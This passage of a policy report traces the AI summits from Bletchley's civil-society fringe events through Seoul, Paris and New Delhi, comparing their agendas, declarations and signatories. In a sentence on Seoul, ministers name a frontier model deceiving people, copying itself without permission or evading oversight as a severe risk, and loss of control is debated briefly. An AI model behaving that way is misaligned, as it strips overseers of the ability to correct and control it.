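Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the social enterprise Promising Trouble, organised a separate event for people without a large institution behind them. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (Coldicutt, 2023), she complained that the government's announcement of the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from academia or civil society. She saw AI safety as mainly a matter of power and influence, and thought technologists tend to treat it as a technical puzzle.

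Her AI and Society Forum met on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection, a London museum, according to Monckton Chambers' *AI and Society Forum event* (2023). Coldicutt's *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (2023) reports that about 150 people attended 18 sessions. The subjects included racial bias, labour organising, AI at borders and in the justice system, and how money flows through the technology industry. Tickets were free, and the organisers reserved batches for people under-represented at the Fringe as well as at the summit, evidently because they thought the Fringe also had an access problem.

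One workshop there wrote an alternative agenda for Bletchley. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, explains that the workshop's leaders started by assuming that a summit is only one part of a process, with important work before and after it. If they were right, an event held in the same week as a summit is poorly timed to influence it.

The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group, was more hostile. It held a People's AI Summit on 30 October, which its *People's AI Summit Shares New Research, Policy to Hold AI and Tech* (2023) described as an "antidote" to the government's event. Clara Maguire, its executive director, said the official summit looked years ahead while ignoring the damage AI was already doing. Two days later, its *Nov 1 AI Summit Statement* (2023) compared Nick Clegg's presence on behalf of Meta to a fox guarding a hen house. Clegg had spoken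 at the AI Fringe the day before, so the group's complaint about company influence applied to the Fringe as well.

People worried about catastrophe also campaigned from outside the summit. PauseAI (2023), a campaign group, announced a protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November to demand an immediate ban on creating superintelligent AI. The summit addressed catastrophic risk but was not considering such a ban. Its narrow guest list and cautious agenda could therefore disappoint campaigners on catastrophic risk as well as those on present harms.

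### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, one of the three groups behind the open letter to Sunak, wanted to find out what ordinary people would make of the week. It worked with the Sortition Foundation, which selects people for public panels by lottery. The Foundation wrote to people on an opt-in list, and more than 490 expressed interest. It then drew a random sample of 12 (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). The sample was balanced by gender, broadly matched the ethnic mix of the population, and ranged in age from 22 to 70. Some members could explain how AI works, while others were completely new to the subject. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* adds that selection took account of how deprived each person's home area was.

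Eleven members of the People's Panel on AI took part in the four days in London. On Wednesday they joined plenary sessions at the Fringe, tried generative AI tools and talked one-to-one with scientists, as Davies describes in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023). On Thursday they listened to sessions on work, watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary and questioned four experts, including an official from the technology ministry. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes that day and notes that the whole project had come together in six weeks.

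The members presented seven recommendations on Friday 3 November, which Davies sets out in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023):

1. A global governing body for AI, with citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of poorer countries.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens at the heart of decisions.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities.
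4. Training to help people into work alongside AI, which employers might help fund.
5. A continuing national conversation on AI, with the Panel kept in being.
6. A shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a protected record, like an aircraft's black box, that investigators could open when something goes wrong.

The members did not choose between the two agendas in any of the seven, and a black box would be as useful after a wrongful dismissal as after a dangerous failure of control. The members, who had no institution to defend, were more direct in their review of the week. They had wanted to hear more about current harms, particularly through social media, and about "practical safety systems" to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

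Eleven people cannot represent a country, and everyone on the original list had already agreed to hear about such panels. The eleven also spent the week at sessions that organisers critical of the summit's scope had helped to choose. Those sessions could have made them more concerned about present harms, which makes their request for more on weapons of mass destruction harder to dismiss. A facilitator quoted in the Fringe's report said that a number of participants left with fewer fears and more confidence that they could challenge bad uses of AI.

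### Could any of this reach Bletchley?

Ideas from the Fringe could reach the summit most quickly through people who attended both. Francine Bennett gave a Fringe speech on defining AI safety the day before the summit, then represented the Ada Lovelace Institute at Bletchley. Partnership on AI, one of the Fringe's partners, supplied the chair of a summit roundtable on what national policymakers should do. Marietje Schaake chaired the roundtable on social harms and, according to Connected by Data, told the summit on 1 November about calls to put randomly selected citizens on AI advisory bodies. The People's Panel made a similar proposal in its second recommendation, but published it two days later, so it cannot have been her source.

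Neff spent 1 and 2 November at Fringe events and in Cambridge, but she had other ways to reach the government. She recounts that on 25 October she sat with Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, at an official workshop on the risks AI might pose to science. On the eve of the summit, Donelan gave a speech at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where Neff talked with the social scientists Alondra Nelson and Genevieve Bell, who were both going to Bletchley. She thought their presence would ensure that the summit considered AI's social side. But the next day she told the broadcaster LBC that the concerns most people cared about were not on the summit's agenda.

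Ministers also visited the parallel events. Donelan opened the Fringe on Monday. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she said some risks were already causing harm while others, including loss of control, were uncertain. She called events like the Fringe "absolutely crucial" for making broader society's voices heard, but most of the speech explained decisions the government had already made. Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, went to the Forum for what Coldicutt calls a "side conversation".

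None of this shows an effect on the summit's texts, and the timing makes a large effect unlikely. The UK government published the summit's objectives on 4 September, eight weeks before the Fringe opened. Connected by Data's October digest reported that Politico was analysing leaked drafts of the communique by 26 October. Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration on the Fringe's third day. Someone who was at the British Library on Tuesday might still have influenced a roundtable on Wednesday, but no published record links a sentence of the Declaration to a Fringe session.

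The claims of later influence are modest too. In its report, the Fringe welcomed that the government's early 2024 response to its consultation on AI regulation covered bias, privacy and skills. But the white paper of March 2023 had already listed fairness among its principles, and unions and researchers had raised these issues for years. Two weeks after the summit, Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) cited one outside reference to the Panel's work, in an environmental charity's account of an event on AI and climate. Two Panel members later spoke at a conference of techUK, the industry association. By February 2024 the organisers had committed time to support the Panel only until the end of March, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024).

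### Was a separate event worth having?

The Fringe was more open than the summit. The organisers livestreamed its sessions, and speakers did not need to agree on a text. Critics and companies also met in public. At Science Gallery London's *Watch again* discussion on 1 November, for instance, Coldicutt debated who should shape AI ethics on a panel with a head of policy from Google DeepMind. But visas still limited who could attend in person. Neff reports that Linda Bonyo described her journey to get into Britain for the Fringe, then asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa.

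The argument against the Fringe is that a separate event can make exclusion from the summit easier to defend. Angie Ma, a co-founder of Faculty, thought the government was right to focus on the newest systems, and said that a summit could hold only so many people while the Fringe could take in a wider range. Space is limited at any summit, but that does not explain why this one left out every trade union. A minister can praise an open parallel event without giving anyone there a say in the summit's declaration. By the test of people, the Fringe did little for those the summit had left out.

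Without company support, the Fringe might have been more independent but much smaller. Google DeepMind was both a partner of the Fringe and a guest at Bletchley. Even so, the civil society chapter of the Fringe's report states that voluntary codes do not make companies put safety first. The chapter also says that civil society groups did much of their work on good will, without proper funding.

As a partial solution, Connected by Data proposed that organisers of future summits include a public panel that sponsors would pay for and independent facilitators would run. To influence the text, the panel would also have to report before the negotiators finished, which the London panel could not do.

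### Parallel events at later summits

The Fringe returned for the Seoul summit in 2024, but on a much smaller scale. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) describes a half-day event at the British Library in June, where experts from Britain, South Korea and France looked back on the summit. The event was useful for following up on the summit's promises, but it came too late to change them.

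In Paris, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in February 2025, shortly before the official summit. The association's name covers both concerns, whereas in London The Citizens and PauseAI had each campaigned on one. Paris had less need for an outside event to cover subjects missing from the official summit. The official programme included the future of work, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported a consensus that the summit had "opened more room for competing visions of AI".

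By the New Delhi summit in 2026, the official event included a discussion that would have suited the London Fringe. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact Rethinking AI Governance* summarises the session, which was about widening AI safety beyond technical questions to include AI's effects on society. Yet access was still a problem. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the summit recorded 600,000 participants but was criticised for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society.

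## How did Seoul and Paris widen the agenda?

The hosts of the next two summits, in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, wanted to discuss more than the dangers of frontier AI. At Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but also addressed catastrophic risk in more detail than at Bletchley. At Paris, they gave most of the programme to access, work, culture and investment, and hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in the final statement. Present harms gained less attention from the change than the wider programme suggests.

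### Seoul: innovation and inclusivity join safety

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They planned to keep safety on the agenda while adding talks on innovation and on sharing AI's benefits, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. The word "safety" was dropped from the summit's name. Ten countries and the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), in which the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals".

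On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed a longer statement with a chapter on each goal. The statement and the leaders' texts are both in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed nothing at Seoul.

Most of what the ministers wrote about the two new goals belongs to the growth and access agenda. Under innovation, they wanted small firms and universities to have easier access to AI resources, and factories, logistics companies and banks to adopt more AI. Under inclusivity, they wanted to share AI's benefits, teach digital skills, and help developing countries design and use AI. "Inclusive" therefore mainly meant that more people would build and use AI. A woman whose job application is rejected by biased software is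 already included in that sense, but the software treats her unfairly. The Seoul texts do not mention bias or fairness, although governments had listed both at Bletchley.

The ministers gave present harms a little more attention. They wanted to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", almost the phrase Kamala Harris had used in London, and explicitly included risks from current systems. They encouraged developers and users of AI to remedy its adverse effects as well as prevent them, but did not explain who should pay for a remedy or how a victim could claim one.

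The ministers were much more precise about catastrophe. They named two abilities that could make a frontier model severely dangerous: giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The leaders also agreed to build an international network for the science of AI safety, and AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

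### Why France changed the subject

The French government had doubts about the Bletchley approach well before it hosted a summit. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes a report by a government-appointed AI commission. Its members largely dismissed catastrophic risk as hype and suspected that it served to justify rules that would protect the leading companies, most of them American. For instance, they objected to a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who train powerful models, because they thought it would slow down foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier. They were more concerned about concentrated power, disruption to work, and the loss of languages and cultures.

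France also had an industry to protect. Pouget notes that France nearly sank the EU's AI Act by trying to weaken new restrictions on powerful models while the French company Mistral, recently valued at $2 billion, was building such models. He warned that France would have to convince other countries that it cared about openness for its own sake and was not just protecting its companies.

Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission, became President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit. In July 2024 she explained its new name, the AI Action Summit, in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). She thought talk of safety tends to focus on risks and puts people on the defensive. After two summits, she wanted results the public could see, not more voluntary commitments. She said the conversation should not be "only for the happy few", meaning that people in Africa,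 Latin America and Southeast Asia should get computing power, data and training. She also argued that the term "frontier models" meant little to most citizens, who would rather hear how AI could detect cancer or improve schools.

This reasoning is strong on access and work. Bouverot said that employers could not transform jobs against the will of the unions, and praised Germany's tradition of consulting them. She had much less to offer on discrimination. When asked how much she worried about bias, she said it was also a problem in the real world. She talked about inviting more women to Paris so that the summit's photographs would be balanced, but did not mention biased software.

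Bouverot also disagreed with the British about the facts, saying shortly before the summit that there was no evidence yet of a risk that AI could escape human control. If she was right, spending half a summit on loss of control would have been a waste of time. But the Bletchley roundtable on the subject, which also saw no such risk in current models, had left the question open for future ones.

### Five workstreams

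India co-chaired the Paris summit, which took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The organisers divided the preparation among five working groups, each under a French envoy. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes their plans:

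| Workstream | Main plans |
|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Shared datasets, open tools and training, through a new international platform |
| Future of work | A network of observatories on AI and jobs, talks between employers and workers, tools to avoid gender discrimination in hiring |
| Innovation and culture | Faster adoption of AI, copyright and pay for creators, reliable news, lower energy use |
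| Trust in AI | Shared science, technical solutions and standards, especially against malicious use and manipulated information |
| Global governance | Better coordination among existing international bodies, with more countries taking part |

More than 700 people joined these groups from the summer of 2024. The Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, report in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the governance group alone had 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. Paris partly addressed the complaints about Bletchley's guest list, because outsiders could comment for months before governments agreed on a text.

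The Paris workstream on trust covered both present harms and catastrophic risk. Its members planned to discuss cyberattacks, serious risks from malicious use, and discrimination, though the press kit has only one sentence on discrimination. Loss of control, the most disputed catastrophic risk, does not appear in their plans. Catastrophic risk had been the subject of three of Bletchley's four roundtables on risk, but in Paris it was part of just one of five workstreams.

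The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists France's three main aims: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; AI that does less damage to the environment; and effective and inclusive global governance. None was to prevent a catastrophe or to compensate people AI had already harmed.

### What the public asked for

From 18 September to 4 November 2024, France and its partners also asked the public to propose ideas online and vote on other people's. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) records 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and more than 121,000 votes. The most popular group of ideas, with 86% agreement, was to monitor the spread of AI and better define its role in society. Harmonising ethics and global governance had 85% agreement, using AI to protect democracy 84%, and stronger legal frameworks 81%.

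Participants chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. People aged 55 to 64 cast 24% of the votes but made up 16% of the population, while those aged 35 to 44 cast only 8%. The question was also tilted towards finding good uses for AI. Even so, 44% of voters agreed with a proposal to ban AI outright, and 38% disagreed. According to the *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024), the organisers planned to pass the results to the summit's working groups.

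More than 200 experts from universities, unions and non-profits took part in a parallel consultation. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports strong support for clear oversight thresholds and a public report card on whether AI companies keep their promises. The experts also wanted mandatory energy-efficiency standards and an international task force on labour market disruption. Participants in the two consultations generally preferred using AI where it had proved its value over using it everywhere.

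The governments at Paris agreed to study AI's effects on jobs and energy, but their final statement did not adopt the report card, the thresholds or the mandatory standards. The consultation therefore widened the discussion, but there is little sign that it led to firmer duties for companies. By the test of people, Paris did well on attendance but less well on influence.

### The Paris Statement, clause by clause

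The summit's final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, is most developed on inclusion. The signatories wanted to make AI more accessible, reduce digital divides and help developing countries build their own capacity. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, had launched a platform to support AI in the public interest by helping with data, computing power and training. These clauses again mainly serve growth and access.

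The signatories encouraged uses of AI that "positively" shape labour markets, and supported a network of observatories to anticipate its effects on workplaces and training. They also mentioned working conditions and dialogue between employers and workers. Governments had agreed less about work at Bletchley. But observatories can only report harms such as dismissals by algorithm, not remedy them, and the signatories did not propose any new rights for workers or duties for employers.

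In the sustainability clauses, governments similarly welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, but set no limit on energy use or emissions. They wanted more investment in sustainable hardware and infrastructure, which would let the industry keep growing while using energy more efficiently.

The clause on market concentration was new and could matter for both agendas. Governments wanted to help AI innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration". The concern Amba Kak had raised at Bletchley about the power of a few companies now appeared in an official text. But the signatories treated avoiding concentration as a condition for innovation, in the same sentence as industrial recovery, and did not suggest how competition authorities should act.

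The Paris signatories said they wanted "human rights based" AI and called for worldwide reflection on many subjects, including human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection. David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty had criticised governments at Bletchley for leaving out international human rights law. The Paris Statement includes it, but only as a subject for reflection. It also omits bias, fairness, accountability and privacy, specific terms that matter to people harmed by AI and that all appear in the Bletchley Declaration.

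In the paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted companies' voluntary commitments. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as AI-generated falsehoods. They did not mention frontier AI, biological weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to have ready. They also did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had asked for at Bletchley and whose first full edition had just come out.

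eTrade for all argues that merely "noting" the safety commitments was close to ignoring them. But the leaders at Seoul had used the same verb for the same commitments, so it cannot show that governments had lost interest since then. The missing subjects are much better evidence that they had.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and rights | Lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy as "critically important" | AI should be "human rights based"; no mention of bias or privacy |
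| Work | Names employment as an area where AI already poses risks | AI should help "the future of work and labour markets"; observatories will study it |
| Catastrophe | Warns that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and sets an agenda for research and policy | No mention; notes earlier voluntary commitments |
| Market power | No mention | "avoiding market concentration" |

Governments had settled the weak paragraph on safety before the American vice-president spoke. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which its secretariat sent to member states on 7 February, already contains that paragraph in its final form. American officials may have pressed for changes earlier, but the speech came four days later and could not have affected the paragraph.

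### How many countries signed?

Fifty-eight states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration. The list of signatories in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) matches the corrected English list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Reports that give 60 include the two organizations, while The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) correctly counts only the states.

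The figure of 61 is harder to explain because neither of the corrected lists has 61 entries. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed it to the Élysée, and other outlets used it too. The confusion may have begun with the Élysée's own documents. Another English version, its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), names Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. It also adds 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

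China and India both signed. The United States and Britain did not, although the first summit had owed a great deal to both.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

Vice-President JD Vance's speech on 11 February is the best public guide to the American refusal. GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that he began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that too much regulation could kill the industry, and complained that European laws on privacy and online content burdened small companies and encouraged censorship. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* also reports his warning that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

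Vance also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. According to the American broadcaster VOA, he told the audience that he expected the world to spend $700 billion on AI in 2028, and that more than half of it would probably go to the United States. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) describes as an apparent reference to China. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the Statement's emphasis on cooperation through international bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

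The British government had nearly the opposite complaint. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that he denied the decision not to sign had anything to do with the United States. Two weeks later, the science minister, Vallance (2025), gave the same reasons in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, and added that Britain agreed with much of the text. Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the reasons in a July letter.

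Many observers did not believe the denial. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI thought that Britain wanted to align itself with Washington and to regulate less cautiously than the EU. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data told Computer Weekly she could not tell whether Britain objected to any particular passage or wanted to stay on good terms with President Donald Trump and American investors.

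Two facts support the official explanation. The Statement does not cover national security, and days after the summit the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Twycross also points out that Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. If Britain had only wanted to copy the Americans, it would be unlikely to have signed the one on sustainability, a subject they reportedly disliked. The complaint about practical clarity is less convincing, because the declaration Britain drafted at Bletchley was no more binding. British ministers may well have had a real objection and also been glad to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

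### Reactions

People who worried about catastrophe were the most disappointed. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as CSIS reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had said before the summit that people concerned about safety felt France had downgraded the issue, and he suspected governments wanted to press ahead without placing obligations on companies. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described Paris as a successful fundraiser that had discouraged work on safety.

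Some of those who cared more about present harms saw the end of the Bletchley focus as a gain in itself. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from existential threats towards human rights, inclusion and the future of work. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, went further and saw a chance to push existential risk off the agenda for good.

Others thought the summit achieved little on present harms. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the Statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered no way to hold companies accountable for harm. Her criticism covered both catastrophic risk and present harms. She saw promise in the summit's new coalition on sustainable AI and its foundation for public-interest AI, provided the foundation was well supported and independent.

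Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute defended regulation as a way to protect ordinary people, such as a worker whom an AI system fires without explanation. She criticised the talk of deregulation at the summit, which she thought would benefit a few billionaires. Tennison saw a contradiction in Vance's speech. He had promised American workers a say in AI policy and criticised the power of large companies, but she argued that regulation is needed both to give workers a voice and to ensure competition.

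Tasioulas and colleagues agreed that keeping a promise to workers takes more than a speech. They wanted action against monopolies, strong labour protections, and unions powerful enough to influence how employers use AI. The Paris Statement contains none of these measures, only a general wish to avoid market concentration.

Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought institutions and money mattered more than declarations, and that critics were paying too much attention to the text. He judged Paris a success because governments had backed public alternatives to the largest technology companies. His criterion is close to the test of consequences, but most of the institutions he praised belonged to the growth and access agenda.

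### Did inclusion displace catastrophe, or did investment displace both agendas?

The largest sums at Paris were for investment. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI over the following years, and the European Commission brought a separate European plan to €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. CSIS notes that Macron framed Europe's approach to AI around intellectual property, creativity and protecting children. The EU had earlier emphasized fundamental rights, safety and trust.

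One explanation is that catastrophic risk lost its place on the agenda because the summit took in more subjects and more countries. There were five workstreams and guests from over 100 countries, so each subject got less time, and many governments cared more about access to AI than about frontier models they did not have. Bouverot's reasons support this explanation, and so does the timing. She had settled on a wider summit with no new safety commitments by July 2024, months before Trump won the American election.

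At Seoul, however, governments widened the agenda and also became more specific about biological weapons and loss of control, so a wider agenda need not crowd out catastrophic risk. This was probably easier because the meeting was smaller and Britain helped to run it. Still, if inclusion had replaced catastrophic risk at Paris, people already harmed by AI should have gained the most. Instead, they got observatories and general language about rights, while bias and privacy disappeared from the text.

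The other explanation, that investment and competition displaced both agendas, fits this better. A government trying to attract data centres has reason to avoid imposing new duties on companies, whether to test for dangerous abilities or to compensate a rejected job applicant. CSIS judged that Macron and Vance both played down rights as well as risks in favour of opportunity and investment. Many companies at the summit had published safety frameworks, as they had promised at Seoul, but they preferred to show new products at Paris, and none presented its framework there.

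Around the time of the summit, the EU also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Tasioulas and colleagues link the decision to American pressure and note that American businesses had criticised the proposal. Concern for inclusion cannot explain why the EU dropped the directive, because it dealt with present harms.

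Competition does not explain everything. The Paris summit included a workstream on jobs and a clause against market concentration. A summit devoted purely to investment would have needed neither, and the largest investors had little reason to like the clause. According to Hallam, Macron said in his closing speech that AI needed some regulation because people would otherwise reject it as untrustworthy. Bouverot's doubts about loss of control also seem to have been sincere, which would have made the subject easy to drop even with no money at stake.

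Inclusion explains much of the Paris summit's programme and who attended, but investment and competition better explain what governments were willing to promise. France's interest in both predated the Trump administration. The Carnegie Endowment's notes on a conversation with someone who attended all four summits describe Paris as a pivot towards economic opportunity, at a time when European governments no longer wanted to be seen only as regulators.

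## What did the New Delhi summit change?

India, the first host from the Global South, held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 and built the programme around the growth and access agenda. More governments endorsed the final declaration than had signed any earlier one. The United States, which had refused to sign at Paris, endorsed this one. But the declaration hardly mentions present harms or catastrophic risk.

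### How India designed the summit

The Indian government chose three guiding principles, or "Sutras": People, Planet and Progress. It set up seven working groups, which it called "Chakras". India chaired every group with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, described three goals in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). He wanted to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and to give poorer countries access to computing power, data and algorithms.

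One of the summit's seven groups, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, worked on safety. It planned a "global governance framework for AI" and a "trusted AI commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems and reducing bias. The final declaration included the commons, with a "voluntary guidance note", but not the framework.

India also opened the summit to the public. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, half the figure that Alanoca and Okolo give, and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) writes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years.

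### What governments wrote under the seven pillars

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text with a list of endorsers. The text has a short passage on each working group's subject, in which governments mostly "take note" of something the group produced.

| Pillar | What the group produced | Closest the text comes to a harm or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | None |
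| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses to copy | None |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and guidance note | "potential security aspects" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | None |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge and practices | None |
| Human Capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "reskilling in the age of AI" |
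| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" |

The sentence on energy and natural resources is the clearest acknowledgement of a present harm, and governments responded by stressing the need for energy-efficient systems. On work, they encouraged training for "a future AI driven economy". Training may help a clerk whose job disappears, but it does not help a driver whom an algorithm has wrongly dismissed.

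Catastrophic risk could fit only under Secure and Trusted AI, where governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They did not specify those aspects. In the same sentence they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

The Declaration never uses the words "risk", "harm", "safety", "bias" or "rights", but uses "voluntary" ten times. Some press coverage made the text sound more specific than it is. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, described a cautious tone on risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, but the Declaration mentions none of these.

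The official wording had been more favorable to both concerns a few months earlier. Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) lists "Safe & Trusted AI" and "Inclusion" among the themes in September 2025. By 10 February, a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), had changed these to "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The draft does not show who wanted the changes. The second change matters for present harms because "inclusion" can cover how a system treats people, while "access" mainly concerns whether they can use it. NDTV's *What Are 7 Chakras Of India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published a day after the draft, still described the inclusion group's aim as "equitable social representation", which is missing from the Declaration.

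### How many endorsed it?

India delayed the declaration's release by a day to gain more signatories, and on 21 February Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days. The ministry's list has since grown to 92 signatories: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. By comparison, 58 states had signed at Paris.

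The endorsers include Israel and Iran, and Russia and Ukraine. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila, Sharma (2026) welcomed this breadth. He also welcomed the attention to spreading AI widely, which he thinks brings more lasting economic benefit than cutting-edge research. But he thought so many parties could agree only on broad and generic language.

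### Why the United States endorsed this text

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, maintained his government's position. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) welcomed the move from talk of "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. He complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" at international forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue. He also argued, to an audience that wanted growth and access, that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

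Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to non-binding cooperation while it opposes formal global governance. That is plausible but incomplete, because the Paris Statement was also non-binding. The New Delhi text differs from it more in wording than in legal force, and leaves out or softens much of what the Americans reportedly disliked at Paris. It does not mention inclusivity or diversity, treats the environment as a matter of efficient energy and resource use, and promises to respect "national sovereignty". Kratsios described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", so these differences probably mattered to him.

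The Americans also had business in New Delhi that week that would have made it awkward to refuse the host's declaration. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists senior officials from the State and Commerce departments in the delegation. Kratsios announced new ways to finance exports of American chips and models, and a scheme to send technical volunteers to countries that buy them. The two governments signed a separate statement promising to move "beyond the paralysis of fear", as NDTV reported, and India joined an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

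Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". The declaration did contain little for the industry to object to, but it was general enough to suit almost any government. Cuba, Iran and China, which are not known for deferring to American technology companies, also endorsed it.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text makes its explanation for not signing at Paris less convincing. Its complaints at Paris were about global governance and national security, but the New Delhi text has less on governance than the Paris text and only a vague clause on security.

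### China's position and attendance

China also endorsed the Declaration, though its view of global governance is nearly the opposite of the United States' view. Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session on 19 February, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, said that countries must deal with AI's risks together, and supported a UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Liang Zheng, the institute's vice-dean, was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience and made recommendations on the summit's final documents.

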